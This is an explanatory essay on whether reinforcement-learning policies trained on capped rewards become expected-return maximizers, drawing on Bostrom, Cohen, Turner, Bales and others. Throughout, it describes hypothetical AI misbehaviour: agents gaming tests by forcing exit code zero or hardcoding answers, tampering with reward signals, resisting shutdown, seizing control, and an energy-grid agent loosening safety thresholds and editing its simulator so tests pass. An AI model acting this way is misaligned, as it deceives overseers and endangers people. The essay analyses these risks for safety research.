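# Whether policies trained on capped returns are expected-return maximizers at all

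## Capped returns, policies and three meanings of "maximizer"

Reinforcement learning trains software, today mostly neural networks, by grading its attempts at a task. A grading procedure turns the result of each attempt into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that attempts like the high-reward ones become more common. In many uses the reward has a maximum, which the network gets for winning a game, for example, or for answering a mathematics problem correctly. Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether this kind of training produces a system that pursues the highest reward it can get, and keeps pursuing it once that reward is nearly assured. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but a fair amount arises because people use the word "maximizer" for several different things.

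A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs programs. Its developers can give it programming problems, each with a set of unit tests (short checks that the code produces the right output), and reward it with 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, call this all-or-nothing rule the conventional approach. The grader can be very small. A teaching example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) copies the agent's code and the tests into a temporary folder and runs the tests. It returns 1.0 if the test process finishes with exit code zero, which usually means no errors, and 0.0 if the process finishes with any other code or takes longer than three seconds.

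An episode is one attempt at a problem, from reading it to handing in a program. The policy is the trained network, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given the problem statement, the files and the last command's output. The return is the total reward collected in the episode. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, write it as a sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps. For the coding agent, only the last term in that sum can be nonzero, so the return is the final grade. The expected return is the average return over all possible episodes, weighted by their probability.

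A return is capped when the total reward in an episode cannot exceed a known maximum, here 1. Capping the reward at each step is not enough, because if an agent can earn up to one point per step and episodes have no length limit, its return has no cap.

With rewards of 0 and 1 the expected return has a very plain meaning. If p is the probability that the agent's program passes all the tests, then

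expected return = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Knox makes the same point about games in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. If a win gets a reward of 1 and every other outcome gets 0, the task becomes maximizing the probability of winning. *F-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, allows any two reward values, as long as correct answers get the higher one. The expected return is then the lower value plus p times the gap between the two values, so it still rises exactly when p rises.

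So an agent that succeeds 99 times in 100 can gain at most another 0.01 in expected return, and only by failing less often. Writing a more elegant program or solving the problem twice earns nothing extra. According to the certainty-seeking argument, which starts from this point, an agent with a capped goal will use any spare resources to raise the probability that the goal is met.

Some developers give partial credit instead, rewarding the share of tests passed. That return is also capped at 1, but its expected value is no longer the probability of success. An agent that always passes nine tests out of ten averages 0.9 and never succeeds. The difference mostly disappears close to the cap. With K tests, any failing program loses at least 1/K, so an expected return within ε of 1 means a failure probability of at most K × ε. For example, an agent with an expected return of 0.999 on ten tests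 fails at most 1% of the time. The choice of rule may not matter much in practice. Li and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model under each rule, and on problems held back from training, its first attempts succeeded 40.6% of the time after all-or-nothing rewards and 40.9% after partial credit.

### What training does with the reward

Most of the training at issue here uses policy gradients, a family of methods that make sampled actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic rule. In current notation it reads

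Δθ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(actions taken).

Here θ is the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and Δθ is the change training makes to them. R is the return, b is a baseline (roughly, the expected return) and α is a small step size. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make the actions just taken more probable. If the return exceeds the baseline, the weights move in that direction, in proportion to the difference. If it falls short, they move the other way. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode, it applies to every action the agent took, useful or not.

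Li and colleagues sampled sixteen attempts at each problem, and in one of their two methods the baseline for an attempt is the average reward of the other fifteen. Suppose four of the sixteen pass. A passing attempt has a baseline of 3/15, so training pushes it up with a weight of 0.8. A failing attempt has a baseline of 4/15, and training pushes it down with a weight of about 0.27. (If all sixteen pass, every difference is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, which matters a good deal near the cap.)

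Williams proved that the average update never points against the gradient of expected reward, and that it equals a multiple of that gradient when all weights share one step size. This is good reason to say that training pushes expected return upward, but the result is about the training procedure. In Williams's description, the learning system searches for weights that maximize expected reward, and the network never has access to expected reward as a function of those weights.

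In his simplest case, a single unit outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If only the output 1 earns a reward, the baseline is zero and the step size is suitable, p rises by α × (1 − p) each time the unit outputs 1 and doesn't change when it outputs 0. Over many trials p climbs towards 1, and the trained unit collects almost the maximum expected return. Yet the trained unit consists of one number, which cannot hold a representation of reward, let alone a preference for it. A large language model has room for both, so this case settles nothing about language models. It does show that "the trained policy maximizes expected return" doesn't follow from "training maximizes expected return" by definition alone.

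People still conflate the two because "reward" has at least three meanings. It can mean the number that the grader outputs and the update rule uses, or what training pushes up, which is strictly the expected return. It often also means what the finished policy acts to bring about, its goal in something like the everyday sense. Belomestny and colleagues write that the agent's goal is to maximize cumulative reward, which is harmless as a way of posing an optimization problem. But the same sentence is an empirical claim that needs evidence if it is read as a description of a particular trained network. For the coding agent, the number is the 1.0 from the script, and training pushes up the success rate across the training problems. What the agent acts to bring about might be working software, a clean test report, the 1.0 itself, or nothing that a short phrase could capture.

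### Three tests

The question "is this policy an expected-return maximizer?" therefore needs splitting up. Three tests do most of the work.

**The score test (test 1)** asks whether the policy scores near the maximum on the tasks it trained on. Many policies fail even this test. After all-or-nothing training, Li and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter model still had no sampled program that passed on 819 of its 3,521 training problems. Larger models can also fall short because training can't reinforce behaviour they never try. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects for what drives an AI's behaviour, points out that many current models probably finish training without happening to try various tricks that would have raised their reward.

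**The choice test (test 2)** asks whether the policy still picks the action with the highest expected return in new situations, including ones where earning the reward and doing the task require different actions. "Return" here means the grade that the training setup would give, since often nobody is grading any more. A high score in training doesn't guarantee a pass. Belomestny and colleagues call a policy optimal if it achieves the highest possible expected return from every state, but their training objective averages only over the states in which episodes begin. A policy can therefore be perfect by the training objective and still behave in any way in states that its episodes never reach.

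The little grader described above can reward an unsolved task because it checks only the exit code. A submission whose first line ends the process with exit code zero would receive 1.0 as soon as the tests loaded it. (A comment in the code says that real systems should add a hardened sandbox and a security review.) Suppose the agent knows about this trick and faces a problem that it would solve honestly half the time. The expected return is 0.5 for honest work and nearly 1 for the trick, so a policy that passes the choice test uses the trick. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, calls agents that go wrong in this direction "reward optimizers". His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines them as agents that reliably prefer reward without the task done to the task done without reward.

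Under the **mechanism test (test 3)**, a policy is a maximizer if it internally computes and compares expected outcomes before it acts. A chess program that searches ahead through possible moves passes by construction, and Williams's one-number unit fails. It is hard to tell whether a large network passes, and many useful definitions don't require knowing. Turner's reward optimizer, for example, need not contain any explicit representation of reward. Likewise, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivated" to model an AI's inputs and outputs, without claiming that a distinct part of the AI corresponds to the motivation.

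A coding agent could pass the score test and fail the others. Suppose an agent has learned to write whatever function the problem statement describes. The tests in training were all correct, so it passes 99.9% of them. Then it is given a project with a faulty test that expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. The highest-return action is to write a function that gives 5. The agent writes a correct function instead and gets a return of 0, and it never compares the returns of different actions.

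A second agent has learned to copy the expected outputs into its program when it can see the test file. Its training score is just as good, and most people would call it a reward hacker. When the tests are hidden, the agent fills a lookup table with the examples in the problem statement out of habit. It fails the hidden tests, although it could have passed by writing the real function, so it also fails the choice test. Cheating during training shows that a policy found a trick that earned reward there, which is much weaker than showing that it will look for the highest-reward action everywhere.

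The opposite mismatch is also possible. An agent might plan carefully and score well in training only because a high score serves some unrelated long-term aim. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls such agents schemers. They compare expected outcomes, but those outcomes are not returns, and they have no reason to choose a high score once it stops serving their aim. The essay gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a rating from another model. In the simplified selection process it considers, the top score can be reached by agents that want reward, by schemers, and by agents with a well-tuned patchwork of narrower drives. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards.

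The certainty-seeking argument depends on the choice test. It applies only if an agent in an unfamiliar situation, with resources to spare and a 99% chance of success, still takes the action that raises that chance to 99.9%. The consequences are the same whether a calculation or a very general habit produces that action. But the mechanism matters for prediction, because nobody can test a policy in every situation. Evidence that a policy compares expected returns would be a reason to expect return-maximizing choices in the untested situations.

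The question is whether training on capped returns produces policies that pass the choice test, and pass it strictly enough that the last fraction of a percent still affects what they do. On one view, the certainty-seeking argument applies, and a capable policy trained to succeed will keep improving its odds after success is almost sure. Turner argues that reward only strengthens whatever patterns of behaviour led to it, so a trained policy consists of heuristics, learned responses to features of a situation, with no general drive towards return. A third view is that outcome-based training, which grades only the final result, tends to produce score-seekers, policies that choose whatever will get a high grade on the current episode. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calls the closely related idea of reward-seeking a natural hypothesis, because the goal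 is simple and an agent that has it can pursue reward directly, without reasoning from more distant aims.

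## The argument that a capped goal still leads to extreme measures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that capping an AI's goal doesn't keep it from taking extreme measures. The cap is meant to stop an AI from using up everything within reach to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom imagines an extremely capable AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it counts a million, but it may have miscounted, and it can't rule out that it hallucinated the paperclips or has false memories of making them. Counting again would make it slightly more certain, as would building a better counting machine or a larger computer to search for its own mistakes. Stopping would do nothing for the goal, so Bostrom expects the AI to keep building.

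*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to that part of Bostrom's book, lists the case under "infrastructure profusion", his term for an AI that diverts most resources into infrastructure at humanity's expense. Bostrom classes this as a failure that ends in human extinction. Such failures require a great deal of engineering success, because only an unprecedentedly competent AI could cause them.

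Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the same point with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom runs a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The program estimates the expected score of each action it has time to consider and picks one with a high expected score. Extra buckets earn nothing once the cauldron is full, but if the broom is only 99.9% sure that it is full and has resources to spare, it keeps pouring, in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. It also has a reason to stop Mickey from switching it off, since a switched-off broom can't top up the water. Mickey wanted a broom that wouldn't try too hard, but the score doesn't include that preference.

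A cap limits how much success is worth, but not how much effort an agent puts into securing it. Suppose an agent has a 0.999 probability of success, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining chance of failure. The first check adds 0.0009 to the probability of success, the second adds 0.00009, and all the checks it could ever make add less than 0.001. A person would stop after one or two. An agent that maximizes expected score would keep checking if nothing weighs against it, because even a gain in the tenth decimal place makes checking the higher-scoring option.

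### The version for reinforcement learning

Bostrom stipulates his AI's goal, whereas *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealized agent that has to learn about its goal from what it observes, including its reward. The paper's thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and software passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and it finds that the reward matches the number on the paper. After that, the rest of the world matters to a reward-maximizing agent only where it affects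 what the camera sees.

With a "1" on the paper, the agent gets the maximum reward at every step. In Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explained why it would still keep acting. A comet might hit the camera, or people might object and intervene. If some action cuts the chance of failing to get maximal reward for the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million, the agent takes it. People tend to feel that spending energy is bad in itself, but Cohen thinks it is unclear how a designer would build that feeling into an agent. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

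The conclusion depends on six assumptions. Cohen defends each one in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and describes where most of them could fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | Where Cohen sees room for it to fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks such as chess, where an agent can collect reward without asking where it comes from |
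| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them | Agents built to be pessimistic, or held close to imitating humans |
| It has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that reward is the physical signal | A program that has only ever seen chessboards |
| Experiments that separate the hypotheses are cheap | Agents with short horizons, for which an experiment uses up much of the time they care about |
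| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | An agent sealed in with its human operator until the episode ends |
| It can beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible | Hardly anywhere, for very advanced agents |

Cohen doesn't expect these exceptions to prevent harm by chance. Using deliberately optimistic odds, he estimated a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent run by incautious developers would break at least one assumption.

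Some experimental evidence supports the tampering half of the argument. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies agents whose reward is the relief of internal needs. Summed over an episode, that reward equals the need at the start minus the need at the end, so the return has a cap. The agents still learned, on several tasks, to use an action that resets their needs. However, the paper also finds that this failure "is not what the reward asks for", which makes it poor evidence for return maximization. Using a reset action is also much less extreme than protecting it from unlikely threats such as comets.

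### The premises and a worked example

Bostrom's AI, the broom and the agent with the camera all need the same five premises.

1. **Ranking.** The agent takes whichever available action gives the highest probability of success, however small its lead over the next best.
2. **Doubt.** The agent is never completely certain of success.
3. **Free resources.** Using spare resources costs the agent nothing that it cares about.
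4. **No closing date.** There is no moment after which the agent can no longer affect whether it succeeds.
5. **A safe extreme option.** The agent can think of an extreme measure and carry it out with so little risk that its overall chance of success goes up.

If all five premises hold, the agent takes the extreme measure. The premise that the agent has some doubt is the hardest to deny, since any agent that learns from fallible evidence should keep some. The other four depend on details, and numbers make it easier to see how.

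Take an agent with a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a current success probability of 0.999. It can stop. It can run a free check that lifts the probability to 0.9999. Or it can do something drastic, such as seizing control of the building so that nobody can interfere. Suppose the drastic measure guarantees success if it works but has a 1% chance of ruining everything. The expected returns are:

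- stop: 0.999
- free check: 0.9999
- drastic measure: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

The agent runs the check and leaves the building alone. In general, if the drastic measure ruins everything with probability r and otherwise guarantees success, it beats stopping only when r is smaller than the present chance of failure. With a 0.999 chance of success, the agent can accept a risk of up to 0.1%, but after the check it can accept only 0.01%. An agent near its cap is therefore very cautious as well as tireless, because a drastic measure could gain it almost nothing and lose it nearly everything. Cohen made a similar point on the podcast Hear This Idea, saying that once the agent is sure enough of maximal reward, doing things nobody has done before, such as taking apart its own computer, starts to look like a bad idea.

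This makes the premise that a safe extreme option exists doubtful for a weak agent, but that premise becomes more plausible as agents become more capable. A very capable agent might find a drastic measure with a one-in-a-million risk, or reach the same position through a long series of small, quiet steps, each safer than leaving things as they are. Also, if people are likely to switch the agent off before it succeeds, "stop" may be worth 0.9 instead of 0.999, which would make the 1% gamble the better choice.

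The premise that resources are free can fail for mundane reasons. If each check deducts 0.0001 from the agent's return, the first check is still worth making because it adds 0.0009. The second would add only 0.00009, so the agent stops after the first. A small deduction ends the whole regress, provided that it applies to everything the agent could use. That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. For example, designers have proposed penalties for side effects, including one that rewards an agent for keeping its starting state reachable. Cohen objects in an essay that control over the world is a good way to keep a state reachable, so a powerful agent would have another reason to seek control.

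Other goals can also give an agent a reason to stop checking. People stop counting their paperclips partly because they would rather do something else. But having several capped goals doesn't help for long, because once the agent has apparently met them all, another check could still help with each one, and none of them gives the agent a better use for its resources.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow warns against a related shortcut, which is to infer that seeking more resources is rational because they would be useful. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. One common reply is that a superintelligence would have to give up little to get resources. Gallow answers that what counts as giving something up depends on what the agent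 wants, so the reply already assumes something about its desires. He does find that rational agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance. This gives the certainty-seeking argument a little support, although in the worked example the same tendency would favour a free check over a risky takeover.

### Deadlines, repeated goals and settling for 95%

Gallow's example of a harmless agent is one that only wants to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Building advanced technology or hoarding resources would delay the milk, but this only deters the agent until the milk arrives. After that, the agent is no longer in a hurry, and it has some reason to keep checking whether it brought the wrong carton or went to the wrong house, because it could still fix the mistake. This is the over-verification problem, in which an agent with a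 finite task keeps using resources to confirm that it has finished.

A fixed deadline works better. If the goal is to deliver the milk within the next ten minutes, then after ten minutes the agent has either succeeded or failed, and no amount of checking can change which. A maximizer with nothing else to do might still act on the tiny chance that its clock is fast, but it would have far less to gain. During the ten minutes, the deadline restrains the agent only by limiting how much it has time to do, and a faster agent can do more. A trained policy whose only goal is a high grade on its current episode has this kind of deadline.

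More surprisingly, a repeated goal can give an AI a reason to avoid extreme measures. Suppose an AI must produce ten million paperclips every year. If it commandeered the planet to recheck this year's count, it could provoke human resistance or cause an unforeseen disaster, and either would threaten next year's production. After thousands of recounts, both dangers are surely more likely than a remaining error in the count, so the AI should start on next year's paperclips instead of commandeering the planet.

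That reasoning works for an agent that people could plausibly defeat. But a goal that repeats every year also gives the agent a reason to prevent anything that might stop production in any future year. Cohen's agent is in much the same position, with a reward of at most 1 at each step for a million years, and he draws the opposite conclusion. The two arguments assume different odds that resistance would succeed. A repeated goal makes the agent careful if resistance would probably succeed, but gives it a reason to remove the possibility of resistance if it could do so at very low risk.

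Another popular patch scores the broom on its confidence, giving it 1 if it is at least 95% sure that the cauldron is full, rather than 1 if the cauldron is full. Yudkowsky told the journalist Tom Chivers that he knew of no predictable way for this patch to fail. He worried more broadly that a goal can look limited while some process inside the AI remains open-ended, so patches to the stated goal may not help anyone who doesn't understand the whole system.

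The patch can mean two things. In the first reading, the broom still maximizes an expected score, and only the condition for scoring has changed. It would then do whatever makes its confidence most likely to be at least 95%, which could mean filling the cauldron or disabling the sensor that might reveal a leak. The certainty-seeking argument still applies, but to the broom's confidence instead of the water. In the second reading, the broom stops looking as soon as it finds a plan with a 95% chance of success. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, and a reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 12* cites him in urging designers to give up on maximizers altogether. A satisficing broom has no reason to push 95% up to 99.9%, or to avoid a drastic plan if that is the first one it finds. This reading escapes the certainty-seeking argument by giving up the ranking premise.

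### Must a capable agent be a maximizer?

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares reason about an agent that maximizes expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how desirable it finds each outcome. A well-known argument for expecting a trained network to be like this is that any other agent can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each swap. After three swaps with a trader, it has the same apple and three pennies less. According to this argument, capable systems won't let themselves be exploited this way, and only an agent that behaves as if it maximizes expected utility is safe from it.

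The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets this argument out carefully and concludes that it fails. (He traces it to Steve Omohundro and Yudkowsky, and notes that Yudkowsky's own views have more nuance.) It relies on a mathematical theorem about preferences between gambles. If the preferences satisfy four conditions, the agent behaves as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function:

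- completeness: it can compare any two gambles;
- transitivity: its preferences don't go round in circles;
- continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, a large enough chance of A is worth a small risk of C;
- independence: its preference between two gambles survives mixing each with the same third gamble.

The argument needs a series of trades, like the fruit trades, that exploits violations of each condition, and nobody has found one for continuity. The closest candidate exploits an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a risk of something bad, whether the risk is 10%, 0.01% or smaller still. Its behaviour may look silly, but no series of trades guarantees it a loss. This matters for capped goals because an expected-utility maximizer that cares about its pennies would eventually stop paying, once the risk was too small to be worth one. It would pursue certainty forever only if doing so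 used up nothing it valued, so the argument for extreme measures needs the free-resources premise even for a perfect maximizer.

Bales also doubts that capable systems will avoid every possible exploitation. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member has them. A weakness that nobody is in a position to exploit does no harm. Removing every such weakness takes effort that developers could put into, say, making the system better at finance, and choosing exactly as a maximizer would is computationally intractable when the agent distinguishes enough possible situations. This leaves a weaker claim, that optimization pushes systems towards approximating expected-utility maximizers, particularly in situations they are likely to encounter. The certainty-seeking argument requires the approximation to hold in unfamiliar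 environments too, whereas Bales suggests in a footnote that, with current machine learning, one might expect it in environments similar to the training environment.

Bales's last objection, which weakens this argument most, is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Even the fruit trader does, if it values a banana now, a carrot a minute later and an apple a minute after that. A coding agent that hands in its program at 99% confidence, with plenty of time left for another test, maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to handing in the program at that moment. So even a flawless proof that capable agents maximize expected utility wouldn't show that they maximize the capped return from training. That would require showing which utility function describes the agent. Bales suggests that the worrying utility functions cover long times and large areas and "aren't easily satiated".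 His example is one point for every chess game won, with no limit on the number of games. A capped return isn't obviously a utility function of this kind.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) start from the ranking premise in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, defining the agent's policy as the one that maximizes expected reward given full knowledge of the environment. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe. To make the objective safe, the designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. In one example, a coding agent runs software for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and passed simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass.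 The authors write that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial training pipelines produce, but this claim doesn't address whether trained policies maximize those objectives. They also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount gives valuable outcomes, so their theory leaves room for policies that don't maximize their objectives.

Cohen has a more direct argument for the ranking premise. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must use its first attempts at each game to learn what earns reward and its later attempts to earn it. Cohen counts this as deliberately optimizing reward, and he expects an agent that has learned this strategy to try it elsewhere and find that it works. He accepts that a chess agent could do superbly by just trying to win.

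The argument is good for agents that see their rewards and must learn from them as they act. It is weaker for the coding agent, which can read its task in the problem statement and may never see its grade. Even the video-game player only needs to find out what earns reward and get plenty of it, and nothing in the example requires it to care about the difference between 0.999 and 0.9999. Turner denies that reward becomes the agent's goal in the first place.

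So for trained networks, the argument depends mostly on the ranking premise. The other four premises describe an agent's circumstances and abilities. Designers can change some of these with deadlines or penalties, and growing capability will make the safe extreme option more likely. But they lead to extreme measures only if the agent already cares about the last fraction of a percent. A policy that ignores differences smaller than 0.1% could look exactly like a maximizer until its chance of success reached 0.999, and then submit its work. Whether real policies behave this way depends on how training affects them close to the cap, which can't be determined from the theory of rational choice.

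## The view that reward shapes heuristics and is not a goal

Turner's case against the ranking premise starts from the policy-gradient update, in which reward only adjusts the network's weights. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought and denies that the agent will come to value reward above everything else. He admits that he believed the opposite even after a PhD on reinforcement learning theory.

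Turner's everyday example is going for pizza with friends. The first bite releases reward in the brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "it will be fun to see my friends", "the pizza shop is nearby" and "the slice is close to my mouth, so I should bite". None of these thoughts is about reward. If you had been thinking "this pizza will activate my reward circuitry", the bite would have strengthened that thought too, and enough repetitions could turn you into someone who cares about reward for its own sake. Turner therefore accepts that an agent can come to optimize for reward, but he thinks this happens most easily when the agent already makes decisions for the sake of reward.

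He doesn't claim that people are indifferent to reward either. In a footnote, he guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

### The robot and the button

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. While the robot works, its network mostly processes information about trash, bins and its own arm, so each press strengthens patterns such as "if there is trash in the middle of the view, grab it". Turner proposes calling the reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" suggests something that the robot must enjoy.

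Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates and considers pressing it. It can predict that doing so would make it press the button more often in future. But no earlier update has trained it to choose actions because they lead to updates, so Turner sees no reason for it to press the button.

If the robot hit the button early in training, the update would strengthen button-pressing. Turner's answer is to keep the button out of reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do. This concedes that the result depends on what the agent happens to try. The advice is also hard to follow when training a coding agent whose grader checks only an exit code, because any program the agent submits could force a passing code.

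### Why the convergence theorems don't settle it

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to a policy with the highest possible expected return from every state. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each state and repeatedly applies the update

V(s) ← the highest available value of r + γ × V(s′),

where r is the immediate reward for an action, s′ is the state it leads to, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a reward of 100 lies ten steps away. After enough updates, setting off towards it is worth 100 × 0.9⁹, or about 39. Staying put for a reward of 1 at every step is worth only 10, so the agent sets off. Turner imagines the distant reward as cocaine on the other side of the world. If the theorem applied to people, their learning algorithm would force them to travel there and take it.

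The argument from value iteration doesn't apply to real agents, because value iteration has to evaluate every state, including the one with the drug. Real agents learn only from what they try, and an agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

Critics of Turner's argument replied that incomplete exploration can keep an agent from finding a distant reward button, but doesn't explain why the agent would learn to do the task instead of seeking reward, unless the two coincide throughout training. If the grader sometimes makes mistakes that the agent can find, a policy that follows the grader scores higher than one that does the task. One answer is that the two may coincide in the early examples, which leaves the agent caring about the task, about reward, or about some of each. By the time they diverge, a capable agent might already care enough about the task to avoid being changed.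 The order of events in training therefore matters, and the theorems don't address it.

### "But we select for high reward"

Another argument for expecting reward optimizers is that training selects policies with high reward, so it should produce policies that pursue reward. Turner answers that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people pursue genetic fitness. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives. It produced people who care about food, friends and children, and hardly anyone aims to make as many copies of their DNA as possible.

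He also replies with an example in which an agent gets a reward in training exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is always the only red object. Policies that seek reward, the goal, or red objects can all take the same actions and get the same returns. The policy gradient depends only on the actions and the returns, so selecting for reward selects equally strongly for reaching red objects. The policies behave differently only later, when someone puts a red object somewhere other than the goal.

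*Optimisation* (2026) gives two general explanations for why something is very good at achieving an outcome. Predictions about how to achieve that outcome may guide its behaviour, or a process may have selected the behaviour because it achieved the outcome. Many real systems combine the two.

The evolution analogy refutes the claim that selection for a quantity always produces something that pursues it, but it is much weaker evidence about how often this happens. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to work with, whereas a language model has been trained on text about grades and rewards before reinforcement learning begins. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, draws the opposite lesson from evolution, which can't plan or model its surroundings yet produced people who do both. Both lessons seem right, since a process that doesn't plan can produce planners whose goals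 may differ from what the process selected for.

### Which agents the argument covers

In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as Williams's rule and its widely used descendant PPO. "Model-free" means the training algorithm doesn't use a model of the environment to predict the results of actions. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses such methods.

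This view does not cover AIXI, a theoretical agent that by definition chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill everyone and then feed itself reward forever. He considers this irrelevant in practice because he knows of no real training process whose results get closer to AIXI as the process improves.

Experts still argue about this distinction. By Turner's account, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio told an alignment workshop that trained policies would by default maximize reward outside their training environment, and cited the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne. A reader wondered whether Bengio had only meant that training searches for a policy with high reward, which is uncontroversial. Turner was fairly sure Bengio had meant that the policies themselves would maximize reward, although Bengio later seemed to soften the claim.

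### What Turner changed in 2025

By 2025 language models were gaming their tests often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He replied in December of that year that they were confusing two behaviours, both of which researchers had called "reward hacking" since 2016. One is specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the specification in an unintended way, for example by hardcoding the answers to unit tests. The other is optimizing reward, as when an agent overwrites the function computing its reward because it wants the number to be higher. Turner thinks that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, and that an Anthropic experiment supports this because the models in it very rarely tampered with their reward.

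It isn't always clear whether an agent has tampered with the reward or only with a measurement that feeds into it, as when a developer asks for a faster program and the agent overwrites the timer. The distinction is also in some tension with Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer, which depends only on behaviour. An agent that reliably chose to fool the tests rather than solve the problem would get reward without doing the task, which looks like reward optimization under that definition.

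A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether reward is its goal. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating how AIs talk in its training text, seeking reward as a means to some other end, or valuing reward for its own sake. Turner set out to argue against only the last of these.

He withdrew one argument. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become an agent's main goal only if training reinforced it early, and that an agent wouldn't know about reward that early, just as people come to value their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But a language model learns the concept of reward from text during pretraining, so thoughts about reward may be there for training to reinforce from the start. He also gave two other reasons for thinking reward optimization more likely than he had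 in 2022. Models may absorb the stereotype that smart AIs always seek reward and then act it out, and models have proved so easy to steer that a developer could probably just tell one to prioritize reward.

How much does it matter what is present at the start? Take a simplified agent that chooses among three strategies: do the task, work out what the grader wants, or flounder. The strategies that aren't floundering always succeed, and floundering always fails. If the agent starts with probabilities of 10%, 1% and 89%, and training follows the exact policy gradient on one adjustable score per strategy, the score of each successful strategy rises at the rate

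α × (its current probability) × (1 − overall success rate).

The task strategy starts ten times as common as the grader strategy, so its score rises ten times as fast. When the agent succeeds 99% of the time, the task strategy is about 250 times as common as the grader strategy. If the starting probabilities were swapped, the grader strategy would end up ahead by the same margin, even though the rewards would be identical. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) describes these as "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it first explores.

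Training on a wide range of tasks could offset a low starting probability of reward-seeking. Turner noted in 2022 that many different tasks might reinforce reward-focused thinking, while each specialized habit would be reinforced only by its own task. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this possibility in a toy mathematical model. In that model, the transition to reward-seeking lies along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, so multiplying the diversity of training by a roughly constant factor offsets each tenfold drop in the starting probability. Nobody knows where real training runs fall relative to this line.

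### A prediction that could prove him wrong

Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. He would count himself wrong if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication showed a trained system that met all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, more than 70% of the time and across diverse tasks.
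- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or fine-tuning on demonstrations of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count.

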